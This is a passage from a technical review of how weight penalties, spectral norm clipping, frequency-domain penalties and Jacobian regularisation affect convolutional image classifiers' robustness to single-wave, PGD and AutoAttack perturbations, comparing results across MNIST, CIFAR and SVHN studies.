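| Dataset | None | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 / 80.5 / 99.2 | 98.6 / 86.8 / 99.1 | 98.5 / 78.0 / 99.2 | 98.6 / 94.8 / 99.1 | 98.6 / 91.8 / 99.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.8 / 42.9 / 89.4 | 83.1 / 47.6 / 87.0 | 82.5 / 58.4 / 87.1 | 83.1 / 60.1 / 88.5 | 82.6 / 55.4 / 87.5 |
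| CIFAR-100 | 39.5 / 8.9 / 71.9 | 43.0 / 5.2 / 67.1 | 39.0 / 9.8 / 71.7 | 48.7 / 16.3 / 68.7 | 60.4 / 45.1 / 62.8 |
| SVHN | 90.7 / 58.5 / 96.2 | 91.7 / 60.4 / 96.4 | 91.1 / 57.5 / 96.2 | 93.3 / 73.7 / 95.9 | 93.2 / 62.9 / 95.4 |

Absum did best against the worst wave on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-100, spectral norm clipping did best by a wide margin, and Absum's worst-wave accuracy was still poor at 16.3%. On MNIST, average accuracy barely differed between networks, because most waves harmed none of them. On Fashion-MNIST, every regulariser raised the average by about 10 points, and weight decay did as well as Absum.

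The clipping results for the two greyscale datasets are hard to interpret. The best cap for both was 10, the loosest tested, so a looser one might have done better. Kanai and colleagues do not report how often a layer's largest singular value exceeded 10. If it rarely did, the clipped MNIST network was almost the same as the one with no penalty, and much of the 11-point difference between them under the worst wave was chance.

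### Choosing the strength for a different goal

A developer who expects an attacker to search for the most damaging wave would tune the penalty for that wave and not for the average. With the strengths chosen this way, worst-wave accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | None | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.5 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42.9 | 53.3 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 55.4 |
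| CIFAR-10 | 11.7 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 19.9 | 45.6 |
| SVHN | 58.5 | 70.8 | 60.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |

Weight decay gains most from the change. Its MNIST score rises from 86.8% to 94.7%, ahead of clipping and within a point of Absum, and on SVHN it matches clipping. L1's score on CIFAR-10 nearly doubles. Absum leads the best standard penalty by 0.6 to 4 points on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, which is too small a margin to establish from single runs. On CIFAR-10, Absum leads L1 by 24 points and clipping leads Absum by another 20, so that ranking is much more reliable.

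When clean accuracy was the goal, weight decay gave the highest accuracy on all three colour datasets, with 94.7% on CIFAR-10, 74.6% on CIFAR-100 and 96.7% on SVHN. Absum reached 93.9%, 72.4% and 96.3%, slightly higher than with no penalty in each case. Clipping did not improve on the network with no penalty on any dataset. Sedghi and colleagues had found that clipping improved test accuracy. The results may differ because these experiments included no caps between 1 and 10.

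A mild Absum penalty therefore need not reduce clean accuracy. But Kanai and colleagues give no wave results for the network with 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the network that withstood the waves was a different one.

### The cost in clean accuracy

At the regularisation strengths that gave the best average accuracy under wave perturbations, Absum lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, compared with training without a penalty. Spectral norm clipping lowered it by 5.2 and 9.2 points, respectively. On the other datasets, Absum lowered it by less than one point and clipping by less than two.

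To explain why the standard penalties fail, Kanai and colleagues plotted the lowest training loss a CIFAR-10 network reached at each penalty strength. With strong weight decay or L1, the loss stays high, so the network cannot fit even its training images. In the attack results, accuracy with these two penalties drops sharply once the strength exceeds 0.1, so a developer has to stop increasing the strength well before it is high enough to help much against waves. With Absum, the training loss stays low even at high strengths, as one would expect from a looser constraint.

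The curves show why Absum can be strong, but not why it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points. If the network still fits its training images, the drop must come from handling new images less well. One possible cause is Absum's effect on the three ResNet-18 skip paths that contain 1 by 1 convolutions, where it acts as an L1 penalty. L1 begins to ruin a whole network at a strength of about 0.1, so Absum at that strength may well have blocked these paths. A developer could test this by exempting 1 by 1 filters from the penalty, but Kanai and colleagues do not report doing so.

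Spectral norm clipping affected the two architectures differently. In the small network for greyscale images, accuracy rose steadily as the cap was loosened. Kanai and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, since hardly any training signal reaches the first layers when every layer shrinks its input. In the ResNet-18, loosening the cap raised accuracy under the least harmful wave but, beyond a certain point, lowered it under the most harmful one, so there was a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A very tight cap also kept the ResNet-18's training loss high.

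### Which frequencies the networks depend on

Kanai and colleagues examined the frequencies of the perturbations that PGD finds for each CIFAR-10 network. Because PGD follows the gradient, the spectrum of its perturbations shows which frequencies the network is most sensitive to. The perturbations were mainly high-frequency for the weight decay and L1 networks, concentrated at low frequencies for the clipped network, and spread across the spectrum for the Absum network. The plots use a logarithmic scale and stretch each spectrum to the same range, so they can be compared for shape but not for strength.

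In a second test, they removed part of each test image's frequencies. The low-pass filter kept only waves within a circle whose radius was half the image width. On a 32 by 32 image this discards about a fifth of the coefficients, all of them for fine diagonal detail. The high-pass filter kept only what the low-pass filter discards, which leaves an image that people can hardly recognise. Accuracy in percent, low-pass first and high-pass second, was:

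| Dataset | None | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 / 27.3 | 99.0 / 40.1 | 99.1 / 47.0 | 99.0 / 13.2 | 99.0 / 33.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 10.0 | 83.9 / 10.1 | 82.6 / 10.0 | 84.2 / 29.8 | 84.3 / 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5 / 28.2 | 52.8 / 19.9 | 47.0 / 20.4 | 64.5 / 28.8 | 82.1 / 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.8 / 2.7 | 36.2 / 2.2 | 31.5 / 1.8 | 41.4 / 4.0 | 61.2 / 1.1 |
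| SVHN | 11.1 / 6.4 | 28.1 / 19.6 | 17.0 / 7.5 | 53.0 / 15.5 | 18.8 / 6.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the network with no penalty lost half its accuracy when the low-pass filter removed a fifth of the coefficients, so it depended heavily on fine diagonal detail. The network with spectral norm clipping lost only 6 points, but without the lower frequencies its accuracy was 12.9%, little better than guessing. It evidently relied almost entirely on low frequencies, which agrees with the spectra of the perturbations. The Absum network was 17 points more accurate than the network with no penalty under the low-pass filter, and no less accurate under the high-pass filter.

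This supports the view of Kanai and colleagues that Absum does not make a network rely on one frequency band, at least on CIFAR-10. The results on the other datasets are less clear. On MNIST, Absum had the lowest high-pass accuracy of all, 13.2%. On SVHN, clipping helped little under the low-pass filter, and all the high-pass scores are below the roughly 20% that a network would get by always predicting 1.

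The network trained with spectral norm clipping did best against single waves, but PGD found its weak points at low frequencies. A gradient attack restricted to low frequencies would probably be almost as effective against this network as an unrestricted one. Kanai and colleagues did not run such an attack.

*Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) supports the finding on weight decay. Lu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.001 and with none. Weight decay raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5%. It raised accuracy on reduced-resolution images by more than 6 points, close to the 5-point difference Kanai and colleagues found with their low-pass filter. Under Gaussian noise, the network with weight decay lost accuracy faster than the one without. Lu did not test adversarial attacks.

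Lu also concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter on the weights. During training, the filters' high-frequency energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay and about 2.4 times with it. But these figures are based on absolute energy, and weight decay lowers energy at every frequency by shrinking whole filters. This shrinkage hardly matters in a normalised network. The tests on altered images are therefore better evidence of a preference for low frequencies than the energy figures.

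### White-box attacks, with and without adversarial training

PGD is a much harder test than a single wave, because it tailors the perturbation to each image and network. For these experiments, Kanai and colleagues used other penalty strengths than for the single waves in most cases. On the colour datasets they ran 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset, training and budget | None | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | Clipping |
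|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.1 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 59.0 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 4/255 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 90.8 | 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 48.7 |
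| CIFAR-100, adversarial, 8/255 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 26.6 |
| SVHN, adversarial, 8/255 | – | 50.4 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 50.8 |

With ordinary training, no regulariser gave a CIFAR-10 network 2% accuracy at 8/255. Spectral norm clipping did best at 4/255, with 13.4%. Absum gave no improvement, and its listed strength is 0.0000001, the weakest that Kanai and colleagues tried. On MNIST, an Absum penalty of 0.01, the strength that had worked best against wave perturbations, gave accuracy 15 points lower than no penalty under PGD at 0.1. They acknowledge that Absum alone does not help against PGD.

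A recent experiment confirms the result for weight decay. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of weight decay strengths and no adversarial training. None became robust to the attacks tested. The paper is mainly about the input gradients of adversarially trained networks, and they ran this experiment to rule out weight decay as the cause of what they saw.

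With adversarial training, all the CIFAR-10 networks scored between 48.7% and 49.5% at 8/255, and Absum's advantage over no penalty was 0.6 points. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, and variation between training runs adds to this. The CIFAR-100 results provide an accidental measure of that variation, because Kanai and colleagues list the network with no penalty at 26.2% in one table and 25.4% in another, without explaining the difference. This 0.8-point difference is larger than Absum's advantage on CIFAR-10.

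All the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, including the "no penalty" ones, had a weight decay of 0.0001 on all their parameters, because adversarially trained networks overfitted without it. The comparison therefore shows what each regulariser adds to a little weight decay. SVHN has no baseline, probably because the network with no penalty collapsed into giving every image the same label, and Kanai and colleagues leave such networks out of their tables.

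Absum's gain is larger on MNIST, at 90.8% compared with 84.9%, and on Fashion-MNIST it scores 65.0% compared with 60.3%. Absum leads at all six attack budgets on both datasets, but the six attacks target the same pair of networks, so they amount to one comparison per dataset. The clipped MNIST network is a reason for caution, because it scored 8 points less than the network with no penalty despite having the loosest cap, 10. Either a cap of 10 is tight enough to hurt an adversarially trained network of this kind, or two runs can differ by 8 points, in which case Absum's 6-point lead could also be variation between runs. Repeated runs would show which explanation is right.

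Kanai and colleagues infer from the gains that sensitivity to single waves is one cause of the general vulnerability of convolutional networks. The CIFAR-10 result only weakly supports this. The Absum strength there was 0.00001, a ten-thousandth of the strength that protected the ordinary network against waves, and they did not attack the adversarially trained networks with waves. It is therefore unknown whether one network can have both kinds of robustness, or whether adversarial training alone would have matched Absum against single waves.

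### Weight decay in two studies from 2018

Two earlier studies were more favourable to weight decay. Tanay and Griffin found that a LeNet trained with strong weight decay needed larger perturbations before it misclassified MNIST digits. Their evidence is mostly visual. They attacked one image of each of the ten digits and printed the results side by side. They also noted that the perturbations for the network with strong weight decay were easier for people to interpret.

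Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, went further and argued that weight decay is the sounder of the two methods. They start from a linear classifier for two classes. Let $d$ be the distance of an image from the class boundary, positive on the correct side, and $\|w\|$ the length of the weight vector. The usual loss for the image is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|\,d}\big)$$

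and with adversarial training, for perturbations of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, it becomes

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|\,(d-\varepsilon)}\big)$$

Weight decay reduces $\|w\|$, which rescales the distances. Adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each distance, as if every image had moved towards the boundary. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds the typical distance, nearly all images count as misclassified and training breaks down. Galloway and colleagues observed this when they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the digits 3 and 7 with per-pixel perturbations of half the full range. Strong weight decay makes a classifier underfit but does not destabilise it in this way.

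They attacked the same kind of classifier with a single gradient step of up to 0.25 per pixel. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reported a 99% error rate for this attack on a classifier with 1.6% error on clean images. With a strong L2 penalty, the error under attack was 64%, and with an L1 penalty of the same strength it was 43%, both with about 4% error on clean images. Theory predicts this advantage for L1 when the attack limits the change to each pixel.

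Adversarial training did better still, with an error of about 29% under the same attack. But setting roughly 20 well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced that classifier to chance accuracy. The classifier with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. Galloway and colleagues think this suggests that adversarial training fits a model to one kind of attack and can leave it more exposed to others.

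On CIFAR-10 they used a small network with three convolution layers, one fully connected layer and no batch normalisation. They appear to have trained it on PGD examples after the first 50 epochs, both with a weight decay of 0.001 and without, so their comparison measures what weight decay adds to adversarial training. For PGD budgets below 16/255, weight decay raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points in most cases and by at most 6.8. At 16/255 both networks had about 15% accuracy, and at larger budgets the network without weight decay did slightly better. Weight decay also made the first layer's filters smoother and set some to zero.

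Kanai and colleagues later measured a gain of only 0.6 points from extra weight decay on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. One plausible reason for the difference is that the small network has no batch normalisation to undo the shrinking of the weights. The networks also differ in depth and other ways, and the ResNet-18 already had some weight decay.

The claim that weight decay is better overall rests on less direct comparisons. Galloway and colleagues compared their small network with the adversarially trained wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 250 times as many parameters. The wide network was more accurate under PGD up to about 40/255, a range that includes every budget in common use. The small network did better when they swapped pixels at random. With 26% of pixels swapped, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the wide network. Because the two networks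 differ in size, depth and training, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of weight decay.

### Comparisons since 2025

No published study appears to have replicated the Absum experiments or tested Absum on larger images, such as those in ImageNet, or on newer architectures. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to include all four regularisers, though several recent studies address one or two of them.

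Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny compared several clipping methods on convolutional networks and found that they improved adversarial robustness only slightly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny attributes this to batch normalisation, which partly restores the amplification that clipping removes. FastClip, the method proposed in the thesis, improved test accuracy more than the alternatives and was better than or competitive with them in robustness. These results agree with those of Kanai and colleagues, who found that clipping performed weakly under PGD. They do not contradict the large gains under single waves, because the thesis does not include tests with single waves.

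Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason to distrust penalties that merely make weights small or sparse. They studied networks that are easy to compress because a few filters or singular values dominate each layer. For a given sum of squared weights, this concentration makes the dominant directions stronger. For example, if the squared entries of a 64 by 64 matrix sum to 64 and its singular values are all equal, each is 1. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 4, and an attacker who finds one of those four directions gets four times the effect.

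Barsbey and colleagues prove a robustness bound along these lines and report that compressible networks were easier to attack across several datasets and architectures. This weakness persisted under adversarial training and contributed to universal perturbations. It appeared whether a penalty, the architecture or the training process had caused the concentration. L1 and strong weight decay can both shrink whole filters to near zero, as Galloway and colleagues saw in their first layer, so either could lower the total weight and still leave a few strong directions. Spectral norm clipping counteracts this concentration by lowering the largest singular values.

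Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, gives the most direct recent comparison of weight constraints, though not on a convolutional network. Pethick trained a small block of a type common in language models on an artificial task with 64 inputs and ten classes. One version limited the spectral norm of the weight matrices, one the Frobenius norm, one the size of each entry, and one both the spectral norm and the length of each row. Pethick measured robustness by certified radius, the distance within which perturbations provably cannot change the label.

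At 70% accuracy, the spectral constraint gave a median certified radius 1.6 times that of the entrywise constraint, and adding the row constraint increased it by another factor of 1.2. This second gain disappeared when only a few rows of the true solution mattered. The results were consistent over three runs per setting and suggest that limiting the largest singular value directly works better than limiting individual weights. However, Pethick paired each constraint with a different optimiser, which may account for part of the difference. The certificate is also computed from the spectral and row norms that the two best methods limit, so a network trained under another constraint could be just as robust in practice but receive a smaller certified radius.

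## Training experiments with penalties on filter spectra and input gradients

A developer can also penalise particular frequencies, either in the filters or in how a network's output responds to its input. Such penalties change which frequencies a network depends on, and several raise accuracy under weak attacks or noise. There is much less evidence on low-frequency perturbations, because few of the studies tested slowly varying patterns and none appears to report an attack optimised within the low frequencies.

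### Steering filters towards low frequencies

Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, noticed that low frequencies come to dominate the filters in a network's first layers early in adversarial training, while deeper layers look much as they do after ordinary training. They tried to produce the same filters with a penalty, without training on attacked images.

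They write each $k$ by $k$ filter as a weighted sum of fixed cosine patterns, nine of them for a 3 by 3 filter. At row $m$ and column $n$, pattern $(i,j)$ has the value

$$V_{i,j}(m,n)=\cos\Big[\frac{\pi i}{k}\big(m+\tfrac12\big)\Big]\cos\Big[\frac{\pi j}{k}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1. The network learns the coefficients $C$ of these patterns instead of the weights themselves. Slightly simplified, the penalty on a layer is

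$$R(C)=w\,\|C_{\text{high}}\|+\max\big(\|C_{\text{next}}\|-\|C_{0}\|,\,0\big)$$

where $C_0$ contains the coefficients of the uniform pattern, $C_{\text{next}}$ those of the next-lowest frequencies and $C_{\text{high}}$ those of the highest. The factor $w$ grows with frequency. The first term shrinks the finest patterns, and the second makes the uniform pattern outweigh its neighbours. By default the penalty applies only to the first third of the layers.

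This partly works against Absum. Every pattern except the uniform one sums to zero, so a filter's coefficient in $C_0$ equals the sum of its weights. Absum pushes that sum towards zero, while the second term above penalises filters whose sum is too small. For example, the averaging filter has an Absum penalty of 1 and no penalty here, while the Laplacian is penalised only here. Lukasik and colleagues therefore favour filters that let low frequencies through.

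The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the penalty, averaged over five runs. The attacks had a budget of 1/255, except on MNIST, where it was 16/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.3 → 90.5 | 30.9 → 44.4 | 10.8 → 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 94.3 → 93.1 | 53.0 → 56.9 | 37.5 → 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B0 | 90.4 → 89.2 | 54.1 → 59.7 | 45.5 → 53.5 |
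| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 60.4 → 58.2 | 5.5 → 12.2 | 1.2 → 5.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 96.3 → 96.3 | 79.9 → 81.2 | 69.8 → 73.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-9 | 53.2 → 51.2 | 16.8 → 17.4 | 9.6 → 10.4 |
| MNIST, ResNet-20 | 99.7 → 99.7 | 45.4 → 50.0 | 8.9 → 21.7 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10, since a ResNet-20 with its filters rewritten as cosine patterns but not penalised had only 12.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tuning does not explain the improvement either, because even the worst setting beat the ordinary network by 14 points. However, these gains were measured at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10. On full ImageNet, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every network without adversarial training to 0% even at 1/255.

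Lukasik and colleagues do not report a low-frequency attack in their main experiments. The closest substitute is CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. The penalty raised the ResNet-20's average accuracy on it from 68.0% to 74.1%, with the clearest gains on blurred and pixelated images. The penalty slightly lowered accuracy on images with altered brightness, contrast or saturation, which are mostly low-frequency changes. Its gains against attacks were also smaller on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, where adversarial perturbations contain more low frequencies, as the researchers point out.

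### Learning which frequencies to keep

Guo and Ouyang (2020), in *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, let training choose the frequencies. They multiply the Fourier transform of each filter's output by a mask of zeros and ones:

$$S'(\omega)=M(\omega)\,F_x(\omega)\,F_k(\omega)$$

Here $F_x$ and $F_k$ are the transforms of the input and the filter at frequency $\omega$. Each zero or one in the masks comes from a number between 0 and 1, which gradient descent adjusts along with the weights. The masks start mostly open, and training closes them at frequencies that do not help classification. In the residual network, the masks removed about 69% of frequencies in the first layer listed and under 2% in the last.

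The abstract lists defence against adversarial perturbations among the results, but the experiments include no adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.1%. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 57.3% under impulse noise (scattered pixels set to extreme values), from 85.1% to 86.8% under fog, and from 70.9% to 73.4% under altered contrast. Fog and contrast changes are mainly low-frequency, and the masks at least did not make the network worse at handling them. But those gains are only 2 to 3 points, and fog is much easier to withstand than a wave chosen to cause misclassification.

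### Whether the weakness moves to low frequencies

Low-frequency filters may exchange one weakness for another. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, came closest to testing this by training networks to favour different frequency bands and then adding single waves to the images.

They start from the input gradient, which gives the change in the loss per unit change in each pixel. Its Fourier transform gives the change in the loss per unit of each wave, so one extra calculation shows which waves matter most to the network. They sort the waves into rings by distance from zero frequency and compute $P_k$, the share of the squared gradient in ring $k$. For images $N$ pixels wide, they add one of these terms to the loss, multiplied by 0.5:

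| Favoured band | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Low | $\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$ |
| Middle | $\sum_{k<N/6}P_k+\sum_{k>N/3}P_k$ |
| High | $\sum_{k<N/3}P_k$ |
| All | $\sum_{k\le N/2}\tilde P_k\log\tilde P_k$ |

The last penalty is smallest when every ring has the same share. Here $\tilde P_k$ is the share computed without the corners of the spectrum. All four penalties act on proportions and none limits total sensitivity, so a network can lower its share of high-frequency sensitivity by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies. Unlike Absum, they also leave out zero frequency.

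Krishnamachari and his co-authors added waves of Euclidean length 4, more than twice as long as those in the Absum experiments. Each cell gives clean accuracy and the average over all waves, in percent:

| Favoured band | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.9 / 31.5 | 76.2 / 14.9 | 96.4 / 77.4 |
| Low | 87.1 / 47.5 | 62.5 / 30.0 | 95.1 / 91.0 |
| Middle | 90.6 / 54.3 | 70.7 / 37.3 | 93.1 / 70.9 |
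| All | 87.9 / 48.7 | 67.0 / 14.6 | 96.4 / 71.1 |

Favouring low frequencies helped on all three datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. Favouring the middle band helped more on both CIFAR datasets and lowered clean accuracy less. With the low-band penalty on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.8% at a strength of 0.1 and 84.6% at a strength of 1, which shifted the sensitivity no further than a strength of 0.5 did.

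Maps of the error at each frequency show that the low-band networks were most sensitive to low-frequency waves on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Averages over all waves cannot show how severe this weakness is, because the low band contains only about 9% of them. On SVHN, the average wave lowered the low-band network's accuracy by 4 points. If all the damage came from the low band, waves in that band would lower accuracy by more than 40 points on average. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 40 points, of which the low band can explain at most 8, so that network was also quite vulnerable at higher frequencies.

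The same paper has some evidence that a low-frequency preference need not be harmful. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, the low-band network scored 43.5% under fog and 42.4% under altered contrast, close to the unpenalised network's 44.6% and 40.9%. An adversarially trained network, which also relies on low frequencies, scored only 13.7% and 18.5%. The all-band network did best, with 59.7% and 53.0%, and its clean accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 84.6% without a penalty. However, doubling the strength of the all-band penalty reduced accuracy under fog to 40.5%, so these figures may depend a good deal on the run or setting.

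Changing which frequencies a network is sensitive to clearly changes the frequencies of the attack. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectrum of PGD perturbations matches the network's sensitivity, so a network trained to favour the middle band receives middle-frequency perturbations. They do not report accuracy under PGD. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* found a similar shift in a CIFAR-10 network trained on low-pass filtered images. High-frequency noise hardly disturbed this network, but the perturbations that fooled it were mainly low-frequency, whereas those for an ordinary network covered the whole spectrum.

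That study also measured what a frequency constraint is worth against PGD. Its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{low}})\|^2+\lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{high}})\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f$ gives the network's class scores, and $x^{\text{low}}$ and $x^{\text{high}}$ are low-pass and high-pass versions of the image. The first penalty asks for the same scores when fine detail is missing, and the second asks for the same scores when only fine detail remains. With a budget of about 8/255, the best accuracy under PGD was:

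| Dataset | Low or high constraint alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Ten ImageNet-based classes | 0% | 36% |

The SVHN network already had most of its useful information in the low frequencies, and the low-frequency constraint protected it, but the result depended heavily on the cutoff. Keeping frequencies up to about 6 cycles in each direction gave 41%, while keeping those up to about 10 gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency constraint alone reduced clean accuracy by up to about 20 points and gave no protection.

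One reason may be that the penalty compares scores only on clean images and their filtered versions, so a network can score both the same and still change its scores sharply when a small pattern found in neither is added. When the researchers also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under PGD reached 11%, which suggests that sensitivity to high frequencies was part of the problem but far from all of it.

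A low-frequency penalty thus moves the network's weakest point towards low frequencies. It is less certain whether the penalty also makes the network less robust at those frequencies than an ordinary one. Brightness and contrast changes hurt the network of Lukasik and colleagues slightly more, while the low-band ImageNet network was about as robust as before. A direct test would run the same low-frequency gradient attack on networks trained with and without the penalty.

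### Restoring high frequencies after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are already biased towards low frequencies, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) treat this as a defect to correct in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*. When they added frequencies back to a filtered image one band at a time, an adversarially trained network's accuracy soon stopped rising, so the network made little use of fine detail.

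Their remedy is an extra module after the first convolution layer. A high-pass filter splits the layer's output into coarse and fine parts, and an attention map $A$, with values between 0 and 1, determines how much of each position counts as fine detail. A small three-layer network then processes the fine part before the module adds the two together again. During adversarial training, a penalty keeps the two parts in proportion:

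$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\|A_{ij}\|}{\|1-A_{ij}\|}-\varpi\right|$$

The sum runs over $N$ images and $C$ channels. Zhang and colleagues set the target ratio $\varpi$ to 0.1, so the penalty allows the coarse part to dominate but discourages the network from ignoring fine detail altogether.

On CIFAR-10, the module and penalty raised a wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 51.7% to 53.8%, and its clean accuracy from 85.2% to 85.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 27.9% to 30.3%. Much of the gain comes from the module, which adds layers. In a ResNet-18, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 47.8%, and the penalty added another half a point. The main comparisons use ordinary gradient attacks, so they do not show whether the network became more robust to low-frequency patterns.

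It is tempting to conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely too much on low frequencies and that restoring the balance makes them robust. But penalties that push the other way help about as much. Lukasik and colleagues added their low-frequency penalty to the adversarial training of an ImageNet ResNet-50, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 22.3% to 24.3% in a single run, with a small gain in clean accuracy. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* tried its constraints in both directions. The ranges cover the four cutoffs tested for each, and each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD in percent:

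| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 84 / 55 | 93 / 54 |
| With low constraint | 79–82 / 56–60 | 87–90 / 59–61 |
| With high constraint | 83–85 / 55–60 | 80–88 / 56–58 |
| With both | 80–84 / 58–61 | 91–92 / 60–66 |

Almost every version improved robustness. The high constraint, which did not make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network more robust, gave 60% with no loss of clean accuracy at one cutoff. The researchers suggest that this constraint complements adversarial training's low-frequency bias. That would explain why the high constraint reduced clean accuracy less than the low one did on CIFAR-10, but not why the low one also improved robustness. Some of the gain may come from reducing overfitting, a well-known problem in adversarial training. In an extreme case reported by Lukasik and colleagues, a ResNet-9 trained on single-step attacks scored 0% under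 AutoAttack without their penalty and 40% with it.

### Penalising the whole input gradient

A simpler approach is to make the network less sensitive to every change in its input. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. Jacobian regularisation adds its Frobenius norm to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_J\,\|J(x)\|_F$$

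Computing the full matrix requires a backward pass for each class. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a less compute-intensive estimate, which takes the gradient of a random combination of the scores. Even one random combination per training step is enough to reduce the norm.

The squared norm of the Jacobian adds up the network's squared responses to all waves with equal weight, as weight decay does for a single filter. Unlike weight decay, it depends on the function the network computes, so batch normalisation can't undo it by rescaling the filters. Halving all the class scores would still halve the Jacobian without changing any predicted label, although the ordinary training loss discourages this because it is lower for confident correct answers.

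The link to universal perturbations is direct. For a small pattern $\delta$, the scores for image $x_i$ change by about $J(x_i)\delta$, and over $n$ images

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|J(x_i)\,\delta\|^2\;\le\;\|\delta\|^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|J(x_i)\|_F^2$$

If the Jacobians are small on average, no single pattern can change the scores much on many images. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives bounds of this type and reports that the penalty made networks up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while maintaining clean accuracy. Its experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the attacks were not limited to low frequencies. The bounds also apply to a single wave added to every image, since that is a universal perturbation, as long as the wave is weak enough for the linear approximation to hold. *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs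 to adversarial attacks*, by Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues, later used ensembles to improve the balance between accuracy and robustness to universal perturbations.

Earlier studies had tested the penalty against attacks tailored to each image. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied it in a second phase, after ordinary training, and found better robustness to three gradient-based attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) found that it improved robustness to both white noise and adversarial perturbations. White noise has equal strength at every frequency, so testing with it reveals little about robustness to low-frequency perturbations in particular. Both papers found that combining the penalty with adversarial training improved robustness further.

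### Weighting the gradient by the expected perturbation

Penalising all directions equally is wasteful if a designer knows roughly what perturbations to expect. Structured gradient regularisation, from *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018), puts more weight on the directions in which perturbations are large.

The derivation starts from training on noisy images. Let $\xi$ be a random perturbation with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\psi$ be the logarithm of $\phi_y$, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For small perturbations,

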